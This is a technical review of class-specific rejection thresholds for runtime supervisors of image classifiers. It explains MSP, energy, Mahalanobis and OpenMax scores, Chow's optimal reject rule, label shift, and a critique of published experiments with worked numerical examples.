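# Class-specific rejection thresholds for neural network predictions from activation statistics

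## When should a classifier's prediction be rejected, and what do its activations show?

A classifier is a program that takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns one class from a fixed list. Most image classifiers today are neural networks, which engineers fit to a large set of labelled examples called the training data. A trained network returns a class for every input, even when that class is wrong or the photograph shows something that isn't on the list. These errors hardly matter in a photo album, but they can matter a great deal in a car or a pathology laboratory. Engineers may therefore add a second component, called a supervisor or runtime monitor, that accepts or rejects each prediction while the system is running.

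The supervisors described here use a network's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes before giving an answer. These tend to follow a recognisable pattern for each class. A supervisor compares the activations for a new input with the pattern for the predicted class and rejects the prediction if the difference exceeds a limit. If each class has its own limit, the limits are called class-specific thresholds.

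### One image through a small network

This example uses a toy classifier with three classes (cat, dog and truck) and invented numbers. A photograph enters as a grid of pixel values and passes through a series of hidden layers of units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the numbers from the previous layer, applies a simple function to it and outputs one number, its activation. The last hidden layer, called the penultimate layer, has four units in this example and usually hundreds or thousands in a real network. One photograph of a cat produces the activations 5, 5, 4 and 2 in that layer.

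The network then combines these activations linearly into one raw score per class, the logit:

$$\ell = W^\top h + b$$

Here $h$ is the list of penultimate activations, $W$ a table of weights and $b$ a constant for each class. In the toy network $b$ is zero, the cat logit is the sum of the first two activations, the dog logit equals the third and the truck logit equals the fourth. So the logits are 10, 4 and 2. Finally the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

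$$p_k = \frac{e^{\ell_k}}{\sum_j e^{\ell_j}}$$

This gives 0.997 for cat, about 0.002 for dog and almost nothing for truck, so the network returns "cat". The highest probability, here 0.997, is the maximum softmax probability (MSP). *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) proposed treating a low MSP as a warning sign, since misclassified and unfamiliar inputs tend to have lower MSPs than correctly classified ones. MSP remains the standard baseline for rejection.

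### Why softmax can be confident about nothing on the list

The softmax formula has no room for "none of the above". The probabilities must add up to one, so the three classes share out the whole of it whatever the picture shows. The formula also depends only on the gaps between the logits, as Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, show by dividing top and bottom by the largest term:

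$$\text{MSP} = \frac{1}{\sum_j e^{\ell_j - \ell_{\max}}}$$

Suppose the toy network is given a picture of a teapot and its logits are 8, 2 and 0, each two points lower than for the cat. But the gaps are still 6 and 8, so the MSP is $1/(1+e^{-6}+e^{-8})$, which is 0.997 again. The exponential makes this worse, because it turns a lead of six points into a ratio of about 400 to 1.

Liu and colleagues took a network trained on the ten classes of CIFAR-10 (small photographs of animals and vehicles) and compared its outputs for a CIFAR-10 photograph and an image from SVHN, a set of house numbers. The maximum softmax probability (MSP) was 1.0 for the photograph and 0.99 for the house number. Their own score, the energy, is minus the logarithm of the softmax denominator, so unlike the MSP, it depends on the overall level of the logits. The energy was −11.19 for the photograph and −7.11 for the house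 number (higher means less familiar). Hendrycks and Gimpel found that even random noise got an average MSP of 91% from a classifier of handwritten digits.

### A wrong class, or no right class

A supervisor has to catch misclassified familiar inputs and out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs. A familiar input comes from the same distribution as the training data and belongs to one of the network's classes, but the network can still pick the wrong one. An OOD input comes from a different distribution and often belongs to none of the classes. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a driving network trained on Cityscapes, a set of street scenes with no class for dogs. When a dog crosses the road, any label the network gives it is wrong. An adversarial input is one that somebody has deliberately altered to make the network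 err with high confidence.

Out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs and errors overlap only partly. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) brightened CIFAR-10 photographs in steps. Their network classified 93.7% of the originals correctly, 80.4% at the first step, 55.2% at the next and 37.9% at the last. There is no obvious point at which these images become OOD, and a supervisor that rejected everything at the first step would discard about four correct predictions for each wrong one. This problem does not arise with images of a class the network never learned, because no prediction for them can be correct.

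Guérin and colleagues conclude that a supervisor's job is to reject wrong predictions, whatever their cause, and that OOD detection is only a proxy for this. For safety purposes this seems right, since misreading a pedestrian is just as dangerous when the image comes from the training distribution. But many published tests measure only OOD detection, and a good result doesn't show that the supervisor also catches mistakes on in-distribution inputs. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) keeps monitors for both OOD inputs and wrong predictions, and adds one that checks whether the system is within the operating conditions its designers specified.

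### A score, a threshold and a safe track

In its simplest form, a supervisor consists of an anomaly score, which rises as an input looks less like the training data, and a threshold above which the prediction is rejected. Subtracting MSP from one gives an anomaly score, but it is 0.003 for both the cat photograph and the teapot, so it doesn't distinguish them. Designers commonly set the threshold so that a chosen share of familiar inputs, typically 95%, passes. A lower threshold catches more bad predictions but also rejects more good ones.

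What happens after a rejection depends on the system. Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Structured Evaluation of Deep Neural Network Supervisors*, propose that a car should switch to a "safe track", a fallback that contains no machine learning and lets the vehicle continue with reduced function. Englund and Verikas had already used a similar approach in newspaper printing, where a neural network controlled the ink feed and a traditional controller took over when the network's predictions strayed from the measured output. A conventional fallback is attractive in cars partly because it is easier to certify. Automotive safety standards rely on techniques such as source code review, which work on conventional software but make little sense for a network of millions of weights. Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2021) later argued, in *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution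 Detection on Various Trained Neural Networks*, that the automotive standard for hazards of this kind should lead to a requirement that such networks have a supervisor.

Building the fallback is the hard part. Ferreira and colleagues point out that a car that uses a network to recognise what its cameras record often has no simpler recognition method, and that the usual substitutes are handing control to the driver or braking hard. The driver may need more time to react than the situation allows, and an emergency stop on a motorway is itself dangerous.

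In other settings, a person can review rejected predictions. Graf, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Toxicity Assessment in Preclinical Histopathology via Class-Aware Mahalanobis Distance*, designed their system to mark suspicious regions in slides of mouse liver for a pathologist, though they haven't tested it in that role. A false rejection there wastes the pathologist's time. Rejections have drawbacks in both kinds of setting, and a supervisor that rejects everything prevents errors only by making the classifier useless.

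### What the probabilities leave out

The softmax step discarded the information that the teapot's logits were low. Information can also be lost one step earlier, when the network computes the logits from the penultimate activations. The table below adds a second unfamiliar picture, a kite, to the toy network example. For simplicity, we treat the cat photograph as a perfectly typical cat. The last column gives the straight-line distance between each picture's activations and those of the cat photograph.

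| Input | Penultimate activations | Logits (cat, dog, truck) | MSP | Distance from typical cat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 5, 5, 4, 2 | 10, 4, 2 | 0.997 | 0 |
| Teapot | 4, 4, 2, 0 | 8, 2, 0 | 0.997 | 3.2 |
| Kite | 10, 0, 4, 2 | 10, 4, 2 | 0.997 | 7.1 |

The kite has exactly the same logits as the cat, so no score computed from the logits, including energy, can tell them apart. Their activations differ, because the first two units are both active in cats but only one of them is active in the kite. The cat logit is the sum of these two units, and the kite's one active unit is large enough to give the same sum.

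*ViM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) explains why this happens beyond the toy example. A linear map from many activations to fewer logits has a null space, a set of directions in which the activations can change without affecting the logits. A network with 512 penultimate units and ten classes has at least 502 independent directions of this kind. The paper cites an earlier demonstration in which researchers heavily altered images while controlling how the activations moved in those directions. The altered images looked like nothing in the training data, but the network still classified them with high confidence.

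*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) applies a similar idea to an aircraft landing network that outputs numerical estimates instead of classes. The paper treats a prediction as untrustworthy when the internal features the output normally relies on are missing, even if the image looks valid and the output is confident.

A supervisor based on activations won't necessarily do better, because the extra information helps only if unfamiliar or misclassified inputs differ in the directions it captures. The penultimate layer also lacks any information that earlier layers have discarded. Ferreira and colleagues note that early layers hold more of the raw detail and later ones more of the interpretation, and that researchers have no settled rule for which layer to monitor. Tranheden and Landgren, whose supervisor monitored every layer, concluded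 that the best layer to monitor depends on the network and the task.

### Typical of what?

Comparing a new input's activations with those of the whole training set, ignoring classes, can make an unusual input look typical. Suppose typical trucks in the toy network have activations 1, 1, 2 and 10, and the training data are half cats and half trucks. The overall average is then 3, 3, 3 and 6. An input with exactly those activations is 5 units from both the typical cat and the typical truck, possibly in a region that contains no training pictures.

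Some class-agnostic scores work better than the distance from an average. One is the residual, the part of the activations that lies outside the main directions in which the training data vary. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) notes that the residual uses information that is lost when the network computes the logits. But it ignores which class an input resembles, and Wang and colleagues say this is why it does worse on a test that requires fine distinctions between similar classes.

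So the supervisor needs a class to compare with, and at run time the true class is unknown (if it were known, nobody would need the classifier). That leaves the predicted class, $\hat{y}$. With a score $s$ and a threshold $\tau$ that may both depend on the class, the rule is to reject when

$$s_{\hat{y}}(h) > \tau_{\hat{y}}$$

Some methods use the distance to the nearest class instead of the predicted class. These are often the same, but the choice matters when they differ. If the network predicts "cat" for activations that lie closest to those of typical dogs, the small distance to typical dogs does not reveal the disagreement, but the distance to typical cats may.

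The supervisor compares an input's activations with those of the predicted class. If the network labels a dog "cat", the supervisor can reject the prediction only if the dog's activations are unusual for a cat. A dog whose activations are typical of cats will get through, and how often that happens has to be measured experimentally. Guérin and colleagues argue that a misclassified input's activations are probably unlike those of other members of its true class. That is plausible, but those activations could still be typical of the predicted class.

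### Class-specific statistics and class-specific thresholds

The rule above uses both class-specific statistics and class-specific thresholds, but a method can use either without the other. Class-specific statistics describe what is typical of each class, such as its average activations, and are used to compute the score. Class-specific thresholds set how large the score may get for each class before the supervisor rejects a prediction.

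The liver system of Graf and colleagues assigns a tissue class to every pixel, and its supervisor measures how far the pixel's activations lie from the average for that class. It uses the Mahalanobis distance, which gives more weight to deviations in directions where the activations normally vary little. Each class has its own average, but all classes share one estimate of the variation. The supervisor then compares the distance with the threshold of the predicted class. It is more common with this distance to pool the scores of all classes and set a single threshold, but the group avoided this because its scores differed strongly between classes. *Survey on Leveraging Uncertainty Estimation Towards Trustworthy Deep Neural Networks* (2023) describes another method that sets a threshold for each class. The method finds several cluster centres for each class, measures the distance from each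 training example to the nearest centre, and uses the largest of these distances as the threshold for the class.

OpenMax, a replacement for softmax by Bendale and a co-author, uses class-specific statistics but one threshold for all classes. As Henriksson and colleagues describe it in their 2021 paper, it averages the output vectors of each class's correctly classified training examples and fits a Weibull curve to their distances from that average. For a new input, it lowers the scores of the leading classes according to how far the input is from each one, and adds the amount removed to an extra "unknown" class. It rejects the input if "unknown" scores highest or if the highest remaining probability is below the threshold.

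*Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes an object detector by Oksuz and colleagues with a separate threshold for each class, tuned on validation data. Those thresholds apply to the detector's output confidence, so the method needs no record of typical activations. Plain MSP with a single cut-off uses neither class-specific thresholds nor activation statistics.

Using class statistics to rescale a score can have the same effect as setting a separate threshold for each class. Suppose that distances average 3 for cats with a standard deviation of 1, and 6 for trucks with a standard deviation of 2. If the supervisor subtracts the class's average and divides by its standard deviation, a single threshold of 2 on this class-normalised score rejects cats beyond a distance of 5 and trucks beyond 10. OpenMax partly does this, since it evaluates each distance with a Weibull curve fitted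 to the class in question.

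## Why give each class its own threshold?

A single threshold is easier to set than one per class, and in one important case it is also the best choice. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described an optimal rule for rejecting predictions, and that rule has only one threshold. It assumes that the classifier knows the exact probability of each class for every input. Suppose a wrong prediction costs 1, a rejection costs $c$ and a correct prediction costs nothing. If the predicted class has probability $p$, accepting the prediction costs $1-p$ on average, while rejecting it always costs $c$. So the classifier should reject when

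$$p < 1 - c$$

With a rejection cost of $c = 0.1$, the threshold is 0.9. The class makes no difference, because a "cat" with probability 0.85 and a "truck" with probability 0.85 are equally likely to be wrong. Designers who can't choose a value for $c$ may prefer to limit the share of inputs they reject. *Learning to Reject Meets Long-Tail Learning* (Narasimhan, Menon and colleagues, 2024) shows that every such limit corresponds to some value of $c$, so the same rule applies. Anyone who wants separate thresholds therefore has to explain which of Chow's assumptions fails.

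### When the probabilities are wrong

Real classifiers only estimate the class probabilities. Fumera, Roli and Giacinto (2000) argue in *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* that this alone makes a single threshold suboptimal.

Suppose a network learns from data in which classes A and B are equally common, but B makes up 80% of the inputs it receives later. The network still outputs the probabilities that were right during training. When it gives A a probability of 90%, the odds for A would have been 9 to 1 in training. A is now only a quarter as common as B, so the true odds are 2.25 to 1, or a probability of 69%. When the network gives B a probability of 90%, the true probability is 97%.

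To accept only predictions with at least a 90% chance of being correct, a supervisor needs a threshold of 0.97 for A and 0.69 for B. No single threshold works for both classes. At 0.9, the supervisor accepts some "A" predictions that are wrong almost a third of the time, and it rejects a "B" with a reported probability of 0.8, even though that prediction is 94% likely to be correct. Raising the threshold would reject more of the unreliable "A" predictions, but also more of the reliable "B" predictions.

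Fumera et al. give an example of two classes with overlapping bell-shaped distributions. Mainly in the overlap, the probability estimates are too high for the first class and too low for the second. Using a higher threshold for the first class and a lower one for the second gives exactly the same rejections as Chow's rule with the true probabilities.

Giving each class its own threshold works because, within each predicted class, inputs with a higher reported probability are still more likely to be classified correctly. If a network is overconfident about some cats and underconfident about others, no single threshold for "cat" can correct both errors.

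Fumera and colleagues state a general result. For any share of rejections, some set of thresholds $T_1, \dots, T_N$ for the $N$ classes gives an accuracy $A$ on the accepted inputs at least as high as Chow's single threshold $T$:

$$A(T_1, \dots, T_N) \ge A(T)$$

The inequality on its own is weak, since setting all $N$ thresholds to $T$ gives equality. In practice, separate thresholds are useful only if they do strictly better and a designer can find good ones from limited data. Fumera and colleagues use a step-by-step search that starts with thresholds so low that the classifier rejects nothing. At each step, the search tries raising each threshold by various amounts and keeps the change that gains the most accuracy per extra rejection. It stops when it can't gain more accuracy within the allowed share of rejections. The search isn't guaranteed to find the best combination.

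They tried it with a small neural network and a nearest-neighbour classifier on 10,944 pixels from optical and radar images of farmland near Feltwell in England, with five classes, including carrots and bare soil. At rejection rates up to 20%, separate thresholds gave higher accuracy than Chow's rule with both classifiers. But they chose the thresholds on the same test pixels they used to measure accuracy, which favours the method with five adjustable numbers over the method with one. The experiment therefore shows that better thresholds existed for those pixels, but gives little evidence about new ones.

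### Unequal costs and rare classes

Even with exact probabilities, separate thresholds make sense if some errors are worse than others. Let $C_{\hat{y}}$ be the cost of wrongly accepting the predicted class $\hat{y}$. Accepting now costs $C_{\hat{y}}(1-p)$ on average, so the supervisor should reject when

$$p < 1 - \frac{c}{C_{\hat{y}}}$$

If a rejection has a loss of 0.1, an ordinary mistake a loss of 1 and a wrong "healthy" a loss of 10, the threshold is 0.9 for most classes and 0.99 for "healthy". One threshold per predicted class is enough only if the loss from a mistake depends on the predicted class alone. If missing one disease is worse than missing another, the supervisor also needs the probability of each disease.

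Similarly, a classifier can have a low overall error rate while getting most of its rare classes wrong. Narasimhan and colleagues tested Chow's rule on a version of the large ImageNet photograph collection in which some classes have very few training images. Among accepted predictions, the error rate was much higher for classes with at most 20 training images than for the rest.

They therefore replaced the ordinary error rate with the balanced error, which averages the error rates of $K$ groups of classes so that a rare group counts as much as a common one. For a classifier $h$ and groups $G_1, \dots, G_K$, the quantity to minimise is

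$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} P(y \ne h(x) \mid \text{accepted},\ y \in G_k) + c \cdot P(\text{rejected})$$

The group error rates count only accepted inputs. If the supervisor accepts few inputs from a rare group, each remaining error in that group weighs more, so the weights depend on the rejection rule itself. Narasimhan and colleagues prove that the best rule (under mild conditions) rejects when

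$$\max_y \frac{\eta_y}{\alpha_{[y]}} < \sum_{y'} \left(\frac{1}{\alpha_{[y']}} - \mu_{[y']}\right)\eta_{y'} - c$$

Here $\eta_y$ is the probability of class $y$, and $[y]$ is the group that class belongs to. The number $\alpha$ is proportional to the share of inputs that are accepted and belong to the group, and $\mu$ is an adjustment that keeps this share at the right level. With two classes, each in its own group, one probability determines the other, and the rule reduces to a fixed threshold for each class. With more classes, the right-hand side varies with the input, so class-specific thresholds only approximate the best rule.

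Their method estimates these numbers from held-out data. They compared it with Chow's rule by measuring the area under the curve of balanced error against the share of rejections, where lower is better. The area was 0.292 instead of 0.509 on CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes), 0.205 instead of 0.409 on ImageNet, and 0.108 instead of 0.131 on iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs. But the method also changes which class the classifier predicts, in favour of groups with few accepted inputs, so not all of the gain comes from better rejection. Retraining the network to give rare classes more weight lowered the area for Chow's rule to 0.213 on ImageNet, almost as good as the new method. Chow's rule still did best on the ordinary error rate.

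### A worked example with anomaly scores

Narasimhan, Menon and colleagues (2024) point out in *Plugin Estimators for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Detection* that researchers have mostly studied rejecting uncertain predictions and rejecting outliers separately. Chow's argument is about probabilities of error, so it doesn't carry over directly to outliers, where the anomaly score isn't such a probability. A score of 5 may be ordinary for one class and extreme for another.

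Suppose the scores of familiar inputs are normally distributed within each of two equally common classes. Scores in class A have mean 2 and standard deviation 1, and scores in class B have mean 5 and standard deviation 1.5. Assume also that the classifier labels every familiar input correctly, so we can calculate the false rejection rate without counting misclassified inputs separately.

A designer wants to reject 5% of familiar inputs. With one threshold $\tau$, the condition is

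$$0.5 \cdot P(s_A > \tau) + 0.5 \cdot P(s_B > \tau) = 0.05$$

The shared threshold is about 6.92. This is almost five standard deviations above the mean for A, so nearly all the false rejections occur in B, which has a false rejection rate of 10%. With separate thresholds, the designer can set each one 1.645 standard deviations above its class mean, at 3.64 for A and 7.47 for B.

| | One threshold (6.92) | Separate thresholds (3.64 and 7.47) |
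|---|---|---|
| False rejections in A | about 0% | 5% |
| False rejections in B | 10% | 5% |
| Overall, classes equally common | 5% | 5% |
| Overall, B makes up 80% | 8% | 5% |
| OOD input labelled A, score 5 | accepted | rejected |
| OOD input labelled B, score 7.2 | rejected | accepted |

The fourth row shows the effect of label shift, a change in how often each class occurs while the inputs within each class stay the same. With one threshold, the overall rate depends on the mix of classes, but separate thresholds prevent this by giving both classes the same rate.

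The last two rows show that separate thresholds improve detection for A but weaken it for B. A score of 5 is three standard deviations above the mean for A. A single threshold accepts it because such scores are normal for B, while a separate threshold for A rejects it. However, B's threshold rises from 6.92 to 7.47, so the supervisor now misses OOD inputs predicted as B that score between those two values.

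Scores are likely to differ between classes in this way when some classes are rare. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Partial and asymmetric contrastive learning for out-of-distribution detection in long-tailed recognition*, found that many OOD detectors do much worse after training on data with rare classes. They suggest that the networks don't separate inputs from those classes well from OOD inputs. If so, a single threshold will tend to reject inputs from rare classes too often. A looser threshold for those classes would fix this but also let more OOD inputs through.

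### Equal false rejection rates and detection

Yau and Manry (1992) noted that error and rejection rates can vary widely between classes. In *Automatic determination of reject thresholds in classifiers employing discriminant functions*, they developed a way to find separate thresholds that make these rates more equal. Equal rates seem fair to each class, but the thresholds that produce them won't necessarily catch the most OOD inputs.

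Suppose OOD inputs labelled B have normally distributed scores with mean 8 and standard deviation 1.5. The single threshold in the example above catches 76% of them, and the separate thresholds catch 64%. If the network labels every OOD input B, the single threshold is clearly better. Rejecting familiar A inputs achieves nothing in that case, and the single threshold rejects hardly any of them.

Now suppose OOD inputs labelled A have mean 5 and the same standard deviation of 1.5. A single threshold catches 10% of these, and separate thresholds catch 82%. With these numbers, separate thresholds catch more OOD inputs overall if the network labels more than about 15% of them A.

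In general, a designer who wants the most detections for a given overall false rejection rate should reject an input with predicted class $k$ and score $s$ when

$$\frac{q_k\, g_k(s)}{\pi_k\, f_k(s)} > \lambda$$

The numerator is the share of OOD inputs labelled $k$ times the density of their scores. The denominator is the same product for familiar inputs. The constant $\lambda$ is the same for all classes, so this is again a single threshold, like Chow's, but on the odds that an input is OOD. If those odds rise with the score within each class, the rule is equivalent to a separate threshold on the raw score for each class. Those thresholds usually give different false rejection rates across classes.

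But the designer doesn't know $q_k$ or $g_k$, which describe inputs nobody has collected yet. Equal rates need only familiar data, which is probably the best argument for them.

Examples from other classes can also help set a class's threshold. Laroui, Descombes and colleagues (2020), in *How to define a rejection class based on model learning?*, classify microscope images of a fungus treated with antifungal compounds, where a new compound may produce a change that no class covers. They model how typical an image is of each class, then set a minimum score for accepting it into that class. In one version, they choose the minimum that rejects as many of the class's own examples as it accepts from other classes. When they compare a class with the others one at a time, they keep the strictest minimum. A class that overlaps with a close neighbour therefore gets a stricter threshold than an isolated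 class. This reduces confusion between known classes, but whether it also suits unknown classes depends on where they fall relative to the known ones.

### The same rule as one threshold on a rescaled score

The separate thresholds in the worked example have the form $m_k + t \cdot s_k$, where $m_k$ and $s_k$ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores in class $k$ and $t$ is 1.645 for both classes. Because $s_k$ is positive, the supervisor can subtract $m_k$ from both sides and divide by $s_k$ without changing any decision:

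$$s > m_k + t \cdot s_k \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \frac{s - m_k}{s_k} > t$$

The right-hand side is a single threshold on the class-normalised score, as in the earlier example of cats and trucks. The OOD input labelled A has a score of 5, which normalises to 3, and the one labelled B has a score of 7.2, which normalises to about 1.47. The supervisor therefore still rejects the first and accepts the second.

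A common $t$ gives equal false rejection rates only if the score distribution has the same shape in every class. If class A's scores had a long tail of high values and class B's didn't, a cutoff of 1.645 standard deviations could reject quite different shares of their familiar inputs. Setting each class's threshold at the 95th percentile of its scores on familiar inputs avoids this assumption.

### What happened on seven networks

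Guarrera, Jin and colleagues (2021) compared a single threshold with separate thresholds for each class in *Class-wise Thresholding for Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection*. They used the rule from the worked example, setting the single threshold so that 95% of all familiar inputs pass, and the separate thresholds so that 95% pass within each predicted class. The inputs within a predicted class apparently include misclassified ones.

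The experiments used seven trained networks: two each for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and one each for SVHN, ImageNet and GTSRB, a collection of German traffic signs. The CIFAR-10 networks were tested on 19 sets of out-of-distribution (OOD) images, including anime faces, fish, textures and scrambled training images. Animal pictures that belonged to CIFAR-10 classes were removed first. The ImageNet network was tested on fewer sets.

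The comparison covered seven scores. MSP, energy and the largest logit are computed directly from the network's output. ODIN is a variant of MSP that first softens the probabilities and slightly alters the input. Two more scores apply general outlier detectors to the logits. k-NN measures the distance to the nearest training examples, and a one-class SVM learns a boundary around the training data. Only the Mahalanobis distance uses activations from inside the network, so most of this evidence concerns output scores.

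The table gives the false rejection rate of the worst-affected class for the largest-logit score, followed by the average share of OOD inputs missed with three of the scores. In each cell, the first number is for one threshold shared by all classes, and the second is for a separate threshold for each class.

| Network | Classes | Worst class, false rejections (%) | OOD missed, largest logit (%) | OOD missed, k-NN (%) | OOD missed, Mahalanobis (%) |
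|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 10 | 8.8 / 5.1 | 39 / 42 | 35 / 38 | 45 / 47 |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet | 10 | 11.1 / 5.1 | 39 / 39 | 32 / 34 | 51 / 52 |
| SVHN, WideResNet | 10 | 9.0 / 5.1 | 8 / 8 | 6 / 6 | 6 / 4 |
| GTSRB, AlexNet | 43 | 24.1 / 6.7 | 33 / 35 | 49 / 61 | 75 / 71 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | 100 | 16.2 / 6.1 | 73 / 71 | 77 / 71 | 70 / 67 |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet | 100 | 17.5 / 6.2 | 72 / 69 | 81 / 74 | 69 / 68 |
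| ImageNet, DenseNet | 1,000 | 27.1 / 10.0 | 57 / 65 | – | – |

A single threshold spreads false rejections unevenly across classes. The worst case was the one-class SVM on traffic signs, which accepted only 0.8% of familiar inputs in one class but all of them in another. Separate thresholds raised that 0.8% to 93.3%.

Class-specific thresholds gave more even rates than we should expect on new data, though. On CIFAR-10, the rates for the ten classes had a standard deviation of 0.03 percentage points. With about 1,000 test images per class, chance alone should produce roughly 0.7 points, even if every threshold were perfect. Guarrera and colleagues probably set the thresholds on the same images they used to measure the rates, which would explain the small spread. For CIFAR-100, with about 100 images per class, chance alone gives about 2.2 points. The spread with one threshold was 3.0 points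 for the WideResNet, so chance may account for a good part of it.

Separate thresholds did not consistently improve detection. Across the 45 combinations of network and score in the full results, they missed fewer OOD inputs in 18, more in 15, and the same share after rounding in 12. They helped with almost every score on CIFAR-100. On ImageNet they missed 6 to 8 percentage points more with all three scores tested, and on traffic signs the share missed with k-NN rose from 49% to 61%. Guarrera and colleagues call the loss in detection slight and well worth it. That fits the CIFAR-10 averages, but 8 or 12 points is a large loss for a supervisor whose job is to catch unfamiliar inputs.

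The average also hides differences between OOD sets. On the CIFAR-10 WideResNet, separate thresholds raised the share of house numbers that MSP missed from 48% to 56%, but lowered the share it missed in one set of scenes from 52% to 46%. The worked example suggests that this is because the result depends on which classes the network assigns the OOD images to, and on whether those classes have looser or stricter thresholds than before. Guarrera and colleagues found that a CIFAR-100 network put most house numbers into a single class. They take this as a further argument for separate thresholds, but it could be an argument against them if that class gets a looser threshold.

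The group chose the settings for the two general outlier detectors using data from the same OOD sets used in the test, to see how well such detectors could do at best. A designer wouldn't have that data, so the k-NN figures are probably optimistic with either kind of threshold.

### How much does label shift matter?

The overall false rejection rate is the average of the class rates $r_k$, weighted by how common each class is:

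$$\text{overall rate} = \sum_k \pi_k\, r_k$$

The overall rate therefore always lies between the lowest and highest class rates. With one threshold on the largest logit, that range is 2.5% to 8.8% for the CIFAR-10 WideResNet. For ImageNet it is 0% to 27.1%, but the overall rate would reach 27.1% only if every input belonged to the worst class.

Guarrera and colleagues simulated less extreme changes on the CIFAR-10 network. They drew one random mix of classes for setting the single threshold and another for testing it, and repeated this many times (the paper gives both 10,000 and 100,000 as the number of runs). The more the two mixes differed, the further the false rejection rate moved from 5%. They report a deviation of about one percentage point. In a system where nearly all inputs are familiar, going from 5% to 6% means a fifth more false alarms. An attacker could also cause more false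 alarms by sending many inputs from a class with a high false rejection rate.

In a second simulation, they multiplied the number of test images in each class by a random factor between 1 and 10, and repeated this 1,000 times. The rates varied considerably with one threshold but stayed almost constant with separate thresholds. The formula predicts this, and since the thresholds probably came from the same images, the simulation adds little to the formula.

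They also shifted the single threshold at random, by up to half the distance to the most extreme class threshold, and found that it often missed more OOD inputs than the separate thresholds did. This comparison is lopsided because they didn't shift the separate thresholds, and because shifting the single one also changes how many familiar inputs it rejects.

The protection against label shift is complete only if the classifier makes no mistakes, because label shift changes how common the true classes are, but the supervisor's threshold depends on the predicted class. Suppose that 5% of the inputs the classifier labels A really belong to B, and that the supervisor rejects 43% of those and 3% of the real A inputs. Its false rejection rate for the label A, counting misclassified inputs, is then 5%. If B goes from 50% to 80% of all inputs, misclassified inputs make up 17% of those labelled A,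 and the rate doubles to about 10%. The increase does no harm here, because the rate for correctly classified inputs stays at 3% and all the extra rejections are of wrong predictions.

Fixed thresholds that give every class the same false rejection rate stabilise the number of false alarms, but the error rate among accepted predictions can still rise. In the earlier example with reported probabilities, the supervisor needed new thresholds after B became more common, because "A" predictions had become less reliable.

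Other changes affect the inputs within a class. Fog could raise the anomaly scores of all the cars and pedestrians a camera sees, and thresholds set in clear weather would then reject too many of both, whether the classes share one threshold or have their own. In *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024) observe that most research on choosing thresholds assumes that the data seen in use resemble the training data, even though supervisors are meant to handle data that don't. Their experiments include blurred and brightened images, new classes and adversarial attacks, but they tune one threshold per supervisor and don't compare it with separate thresholds for each class. Guarrera and colleagues also leave changes within classes to future work, along with classes that have too few examples to set a meaningful threshold.

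## How do methods model the typical activations of each class?

Before a supervisor can apply a threshold for "cat", it needs a record of the activations that cats normally produce and a measure of how far a new input's activations differ from that record. Most published methods build and use the record in much the same way, though their details differ considerably.

### The common procedure

The designer first chooses which layers to monitor. Many methods use only the penultimate layer, while others use every layer. In the earlier layers of an image network, the units form groups called channels, and each channel responds to one visual pattern, such as an edge, at every position in the image. These layers can produce hundreds of thousands of activations per image, so designers usually reduce each channel to a single number, such as its largest activation.

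Next, the designer runs the training inputs through the network and sorts them by class. Most methods drop the inputs that the network misclassifies, because mislabelled and borderline examples would distort the record of typical activations. Johnsen and Remonato (2024), in *SafetyCage*, use training inputs but suggest that test inputs might be better, since a network tends to be overconfident about its training examples.

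The designer then summarises each class. Some methods store only the range of each activation or which units were active, but the ones in this section store averages, spreads or whole distributions. When a new input arrives, the supervisor usually compares its activations with the summary for the predicted class. If the summary consists of a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ for each monitored activation (or feature), a simple anomaly score is the squared standardised distance:

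$$D^2 = \sum_d \left(\frac{h_d - \mu_{\hat{y},d}}{\sigma_{\hat{y},d}}\right)^2$$

Suppose the supervisor monitors two features, and an input lies 2 units from its class mean on the first and 1 unit on the second. If the class has standard deviations of 1 and 0.5, the input is two standard deviations away on both features, and $D^2$ is 4 + 4 = 8. For independent, normally distributed features, 95% of the class has a $D^2$ below 5.99, so a supervisor that uses 5.99 as its limit rejects the input. If the standard deviations are 2 and 1 instead, $D^2$ is 1 + 1 = 2, and the supervisor accepts the same input.

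This score is normalised for each class, so both classes can use the same limit of 5.99, the 95th percentile of the chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom. That distribution describes the sum of two squared independent standard normal variables. With 128 features, the limit is about 155.

### OpenMax and the most distant training examples

OpenMax models only how far training examples lie from their class average, not how each feature varies. In *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, Bendale and Boult (2015) fit a Weibull curve, a standard model for extreme values, to just the 20 largest distances in each class. The fitted curve $F_k(d)$ estimates the probability that an input at distance $d$ is an outlier for class $k$.

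They considered a simple limit on the distance but thought that activations differed too much between classes for one shared limit. They also considered a limit on the outlier probability, but the right level depends on unknown inputs that nobody has seen. So they use the outlier probability to lower the logits gradually. For the class with the $i$-th highest logit among the top $\alpha$ classes (ten in their experiments), the new logit is

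$$\hat{\ell}_i = \omega_i\,\ell_i, \qquad \omega_i = 1 - \frac{\alpha - i}{\alpha}\,F_i(d_i)$$

The amounts removed become the logit of an extra "unknown" class:

$$\hat{\ell}_{\text{unknown}} = \sum_i (1 - \omega_i)\,\ell_i$$

(The algorithm printed in the paper has $1 - F_i$ where this formula has $F_i$. That would penalise typical inputs, and the paper's text describes the version given here.)

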